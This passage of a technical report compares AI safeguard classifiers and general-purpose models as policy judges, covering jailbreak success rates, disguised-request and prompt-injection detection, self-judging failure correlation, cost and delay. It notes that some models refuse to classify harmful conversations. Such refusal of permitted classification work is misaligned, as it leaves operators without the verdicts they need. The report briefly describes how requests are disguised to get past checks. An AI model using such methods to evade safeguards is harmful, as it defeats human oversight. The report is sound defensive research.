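| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 independent attempts. This rate is thousands of times higher than Anthropic's 0.0051 per thousand, but Gray Swan counts single breaks, while Anthropic counts strategies that work on at least six questions. A single answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with a whole process.

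Results can also go out of date within days. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. It asks developers to report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once bypassed, with separate results for each major version of the service.

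### Images, speech and video

OpenAI's published tests of its image, voice and video checks aren't comparable with Anthropic's red-teaming. The figures for ChatGPT Images and Sora 2 measure how much violating content the checks caught, but not how long it would take someone to get past them if they could see each block and try again. The GPT-Live results don't measure this either, because the red-teamers didn't have to get past the outside checks.

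Researchers have mostly tested their classifiers for these media on fixed benchmarks, which have the same limitation. A bounty for image or video checks would also need a different way to grade success, because a list of facts can't capture everything that makes a picture harmful.

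## Dedicated classifiers compared with general-purpose models

Operators have three main choices of policy model for text: a small dedicated classifier such as Llama Guard or Shieldstral, a reasoning model tuned to read policies such as gpt-oss-safeguard, or an untuned general-purpose model prompted with the rules, like the one Uber uses. They could also ask the protected model to check its own conversations, which avoids running a second model but risks repeating the same mistakes.

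### OpenAI's comparison

In October 2025, OpenAI compared its tuned reasoning models with general-purpose ones on three tests. The first is the multi-policy test, which requires the right label under every policy at once. The others are the moderation dataset OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public set of questions people asked a chatbot.

| Model | Type | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
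|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | Tuned to read policies | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Tuned to read policies | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Tuned to read policies | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | General-purpose | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General-purpose | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

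The safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of the two gpt-oss models, so the table shows the effect of the tuning. Tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points on the multi-policy test but by less than 3 on each of the others. It evidently helps most when the model has to distinguish between several policies. Model size mattered much less, since the 20b safeguard model matched or beat the 120b one on both F1 tests.

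GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model, scored lower than both open safeguard models on the multi-policy test and higher than both on ToxicChat. Its ToxicChat lead of 1.1 to 1.7 points could be chance. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the ToxicChat test set has about 5,100 prompts, roughly 7% of them toxic. If OpenAI used the whole set, it measured recall on about 360 prompts, so the recall figure is uncertain by about four points either way.

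The multi-policy test may also favour OpenAI's tuned models. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to match expert judgments under its policies, and the labels in this internal test presumably come from similar experts. On ToxicChat, where OpenAI used a short hand-written prompt, the tuned models had no clear advantage over GPT-5 Thinking.

### Why exact agreement gives low scores

Even the best model got barely half of the multi-policy items right, mainly because one wrong label is enough to fail an item. For a model with accuracy a under each of k policies and independent errors:

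exact agreement = aᵏ

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten and errors were independent across them, Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would correspond to 93.7% accuracy on each policy, and gpt-oss-120b's 32.5% to 89.4%. The gap of about 20 points between the published scores would then be about 4 points per policy. The true accuracies are probably somewhat lower, because a confusing message tends to cause errors under several policies at once.

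Exact agreement is a sensible measure for a service that responds differently to each violation, for example by sending threats to one team and spam to another. It is too strict for a service that blocks everything that breaks a rule, because the service still blocks a message that breaks three rules if the model detects only two of them.

### Newer models and longer policies

GPT-5 Thinking is now several generations old. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, compared gpt-oss-safeguard with ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave each model a conversation and a policy and asked it to list every rule that the conversation broke. The test has 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty:

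- At the first level, each rule stands alone, and a policy has 16 rules on average.
- The second level adds exceptions and conditions that can change the verdict on another rule, for an average of 29 rules.
- The third level rewrites such policies with invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The average is 33 rules.

The table gives the share of conversations in which the model's list was exactly right.

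| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy in one prompt* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| *One rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
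| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

With the whole policy in one prompt, the general-purpose models did far better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which failed almost completely once rules had exceptions. Most of that gap closed when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at the second level. It can apply a rule and its exception fairly well, but it has trouble finding the relevant exception in a long policy. Checking rules separately requires 16 to 33 calls per conversation.

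These scores also look worse than the error rates on individual rules. The disagreement rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 0.6 of 16 rules per conversation at the first level and about 1 of 29 at the second. Its error rate per rule was therefore just under 4% at both levels, so the longer list may explain most of the drop in its score from 54.0% to 35.3%. With invented concepts, the error rate roughly doubled.

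Two features of the test favour the general-purpose models. First, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the policies and decide the correct labels, and their successors may label cases the same way. Second, the scores leave out cases in which a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the time when given the whole policy and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-120b refused 0.5%. A model trained to avoid harmful subjects can evidently refuse to classify them, and a live service would have to decide whether to block or release the unclassified messages.

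### Ordinary moderation

Small classifiers do much better when the policy covers familiar harms. *Shieldstral* reports that Mistral's three-billion-parameter classifier and OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged an F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, even though Mistral ran the OpenAI model at its highest reasoning setting. The classifier was not trained on the test items, but its training on many public safety datasets probably helped. On Mistral's test with unfamiliar categories, gpt-oss-safeguard was slightly ahead.

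*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reached a similar result with newer general-purpose models. It tested 33 policy models from 17 developers, and none of the three researchers works for a company that sells such models. The content moderation test used clearly harmful or clearly harmless examples in 11 categories. The table shows the five models with the highest recall on responses; the differences in recall between the dedicated and general-purpose models were not statistically significant.

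| Model | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Dedicated | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard | Dedicated | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |

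The test has only 300 harmless responses, so a classifier that wrongly flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 1%. That would be 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. The test also excludes borderline examples, on which the models are most likely to differ.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports very different results on other material. On average, the general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones. WildGuard, a dedicated classifier with seven billion parameters, wrongly flagged 13% and missed 11%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5% of harmless items but missed 35% of harmful ones. The best general-purpose models did better than their average, and some of the dedicated classifiers had trained on data from the benchmarks. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a large model will be lenient with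 harmless content by default.

General-purpose models look stronger at checking several media together. On *Omni-UBench* (2026), which combines scores for safety, utility and reliability, the general-purpose MiMo-V2.5 scored 91.9 and OmniGuard, the best dedicated model, scored 86.0. On safety alone, the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni scored 87.2 and OmniGuard scored 67.1. These scores don't account for the cost of running each model, and MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, about 44 times as many as OmniGuard.

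### Disguised requests

Waibl and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, and general-purpose models did better than dedicated classifiers on these. The researchers disguised both harmless and harmful requests, for example by writing them in code or placing them in a role-play, so the correct verdict depends on the underlying request.

Lakera Guard, a dedicated detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. The dedicated detectors seem to react to the disguise itself, while a general-purpose model can often work out what the user is asking. A 14% false positive rate would still be far too high for ordinary traffic, but few ordinary users disguise their requests like this.

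An operator can't assume that a newer general-purpose model will catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer requests than GPT-5.2, at 12.5%, but it also caught fewer attacks, at 86.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7%.

The comparison leaves out some dedicated classifiers because the researchers tested each one only on its main task. Qwen3Guard, which judges content, wasn't tested on the jailbreaks. Classifiers like Anthropic's, which are trained on both harmful and harmless disguised examples, might do much better than detectors that look for signs of an attack. Dedicated detectors also outperformed general-purpose models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general-purpose models were told to look for harm, and a prompt about injections might have narrowed the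 gap.

### When the protected model judges itself

An operator can use the protected model as its own judge by giving it a new prompt that contains the policy and the exchange and asks for a verdict. The operator doesn't have to host another model, and the judge is as capable as the model it checks. If the protected model can write an answer in an obscure cipher or a rare language, it can probably read that answer too, but a small classifier may not be able to.

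The risk is that both steps fail on the same requests. If the model believes a false story about a vaccine laboratory when it answers, it may believe the story again when it judges. Suppose the model wrongly answers a share m₁ of harmful requests, the judge misses a share m₂ of harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

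If two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are unrelated, 1% of those requests get through both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. If both checks miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

*BELLS-O* accidentally showed that a model can treat text from its own family differently. In the first run, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful content, well ahead of every other model. An uncensored model from the same company, Mistral, had written 380 of the harmful prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had another model reword them, Ministral's recall fell to 94%, and no other model's score changed much. The researchers concluded that Ministral had detected a statistical trace of the model that wrote the prompts.

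That trace helped Ministral only because all the machine-written prompts in the test were harmful, which made the model family's style a clue to the right answer. A model judging its own answers would get no such clue, because it writes harmless and harmful answers in the same style. The result is evidence that verdicts can depend on who wrote the text, which is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how often a model repeats its original mistake when judging its own answers.

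Combining several general-purpose judges may not help much either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* reports only modest gains, perhaps because the judges tend to miss the same attacks. An activation probe also depends on the protected model, but Anthropic found that its probe and a text classifier corrected each other's mistakes better than two text classifiers did.

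An operator can test whether a classifier misses the same attacks as the protected model by running it on attacks that have already succeeded against that model. Suppose a self-judge catches 95% of all harmful requests but only 40% of those attacks, while a small classifier catches 90% of all harmful requests and 70% of the attacks. The small classifier is the better second layer, even though its overall recall is lower.

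### Delay and cost

Almost every dedicated classifier in *BELLS-O* returned a verdict within half a second, and Ministral 3B was the only general-purpose model to do so. On content moderation, the typical dedicated classifier was about five times faster. Part of the difference is network time, which affects models accessed through a company's service but not those run on the operator's own hardware. Among models accessed over the network, dedicated ones were still about three times faster.

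Much of the remaining delay comes from writing out reasoning. According to *RealGuard*, the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner takes 792 ms per check, while the RealGuard classifier, which is the same size but doesn't write out its reasoning, takes 57 ms. RealGuard also scores slightly higher on prompts, with an F1 of 82.8% compared with 81.0%. GLiGuard, one of the smallest classifiers, takes 26 ms, and Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 only 1.4 points below that of the best larger classifier they tested. Written reasoning therefore isn't worth the delay for familiar harms, but it helps more with complicated policies. In *SafePyramid*, the highest reasoning setting barely improved GPT-5.5's results on separate rules but helped considerably with exceptions and invented concepts.

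A lightweight general-purpose model can be fast enough for live use. Singapore's public-service chatbots share a checking service that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, according to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*.

Cost depends heavily on whether the operator batches responses. Qwen3Guard costs $0.086 per 1,000 responses when it processes them one at a time, not much less than gpt-oss-120b at $0.107. Batching lowers Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.011, about 1/86 of the cost of GPT-5.2.

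### Decision models and Red Hat's benchmark

Decision models, a new kind of product, may narrow these gaps. They accept written criteria, as general-purpose models do, but return only a score. TypeSafe's Jev came first, and Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI have since released their own. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant. Three could reach at least 80% precision and 80% recall at a suitable threshold. The task was to find errors such as failed bookings, so the result doesn't show how well these models detect harmful content.

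Red Hat, which sells software for running AI in companies, applied the idea to safety. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (October 2026), Geada, Misiura and Cyril compared Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. They describe a choice between the flexibility of a language model used as a judge and the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails.

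Red Hat has a commercial interest in the traditional side of that comparison. A vendor can measure accurately and still favour its own product by choosing test messages, thresholds or hardware that suit it. An operator could check for this by running both products on its own labelled messages and tuning the threshold separately for each.

The test by Artificial Analysis has a similar complication, because the company worked in partnership with Nvidia, whose classifiers were among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently, and it published every prompt. The prompts show that it wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it on three datasets that define harm differently. A wrong verdict could therefore mean that the model misapplied the policy, or that the policy didn't match the dataset's labels.

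### Policy changes, explanations and labels

An operator can change the rules in a prompt within minutes, while Anthropic needed several weeks to revise and retrain its biology classifier. OpenAI gives this speed as a main reason for using Safety Reasoner when it launches new models. However, the operator should test each edit before relying on it, because gpt-oss-safeguard did badly on cases like a rule with a new exemption when it had to read the whole policy.

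Few dedicated classifiers explain their verdicts. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models built or tuned for this job, and only three, including gpt-oss-safeguard, generate explanations. An explanation can help a reviewer see why a verdict was wrong. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one that it endorsed. A reviewer could spot that mistake in a written explanation but not in a score of 0.93. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so it is more useful for finding errors than for proving that a decision was sound.

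The case for a dedicated classifier is strongest when a service has a large set of good labels. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of them can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests training one when complex risks require higher performance. OpenAI's launch announcement recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle less well. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the choice depends on how many labels are available. A small classifier can learn distinctions from examples that are hard to put in writing, but a service with few examples has to rely on the written rules.

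### A stable policy with heavy traffic

Suppose a general chatbot produces 10 million responses a day. Its policy covers violence, hate, self-harm and other common subjects, and it changes about once a year. At the costs in *BELLS-O*, checking every response would cost:

| Model | Cost per day | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, batched | $110 | Depends on the batch |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, one at a time | $860 | 0.13 s |
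| gpt-oss-120b | $1,070 | 0.76 s |
| GPT-5.2 | $9,500 | 1.12 s |

Recall was about the same for all three models, so the dedicated classifier is the clear choice. If its categories don't fit the policy, the operator can train its own. Suppose that 30,000 labels cost $1 each and the new classifier costs as much to run as a batched Qwen3Guard. The number of checks needed to recover the money is:

N = cost of labels / saving per check

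The saving over gpt-oss-120b is $0.096 per 1,000 checks, so N is about 310 million, which this service would reach in a month.

The operator should use its own traffic to set the threshold before launch, because the benchmark results don't rule out a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would mean 100,000 wrongly flagged responses a day. The operator could also send flagged responses to a reasoning model for a second check. If the classifier flags 1% of responses, running gpt-oss-120b on those would add only about $11 a day.

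### A new policy with few examples

Suppose a city's housing office launches a chatbot for tenants that answers 20,000 questions a day. The chatbot may explain the law, but it may not tell a tenant whether to withhold rent unless it is repeating official advice in an emergency. The policy has eight rules of this kind, several with exemptions, and the lawyers expect to revise them monthly. The office has 40 labelled examples.

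Training a classifier makes little sense here. Forty examples are far too few, and no public dataset covers these rules. Even if the office bought 30,000 labels at $1 each, it would take about five years to recover the cost, assuming the alternative is a reasoning model that checks each answer against the eight rules separately. A revision to the rules next month could also make many of the labels wrong.

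A good starting point is to call gpt-oss-safeguard-120b separately for each rule, with that rule's exceptions in the prompt. With eight rules, a lawyer can match the exceptions to the rules by hand. In *SafePyramid*, when rules had exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b used this way was exactly right for 42.3% of conversations, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5.5 reading the whole policy. GPT-5.5 reached 51.5% when given one rule at a time, so it is an alternative if the office accepts its refusals and can send tenants' conversations to an outside company.

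Eight calls for each of 20,000 answers would cost about $17 a day at the price of gpt-oss-120b. The policy text and written reasoning would add to that, but the total would still be small. The calls can run in parallel, so a tenant might wait about a second longer for an answer.

The 40 examples are enough to reveal a badly written rule but not to choose between similar models. If a model gets 36 of them right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. Staff could therefore review 100 answers a day, half flagged and half chosen at random from the rest. After a year, the office would have 36,500 labels, enough to try training a dedicated classifier if the rules have stopped changing by then.
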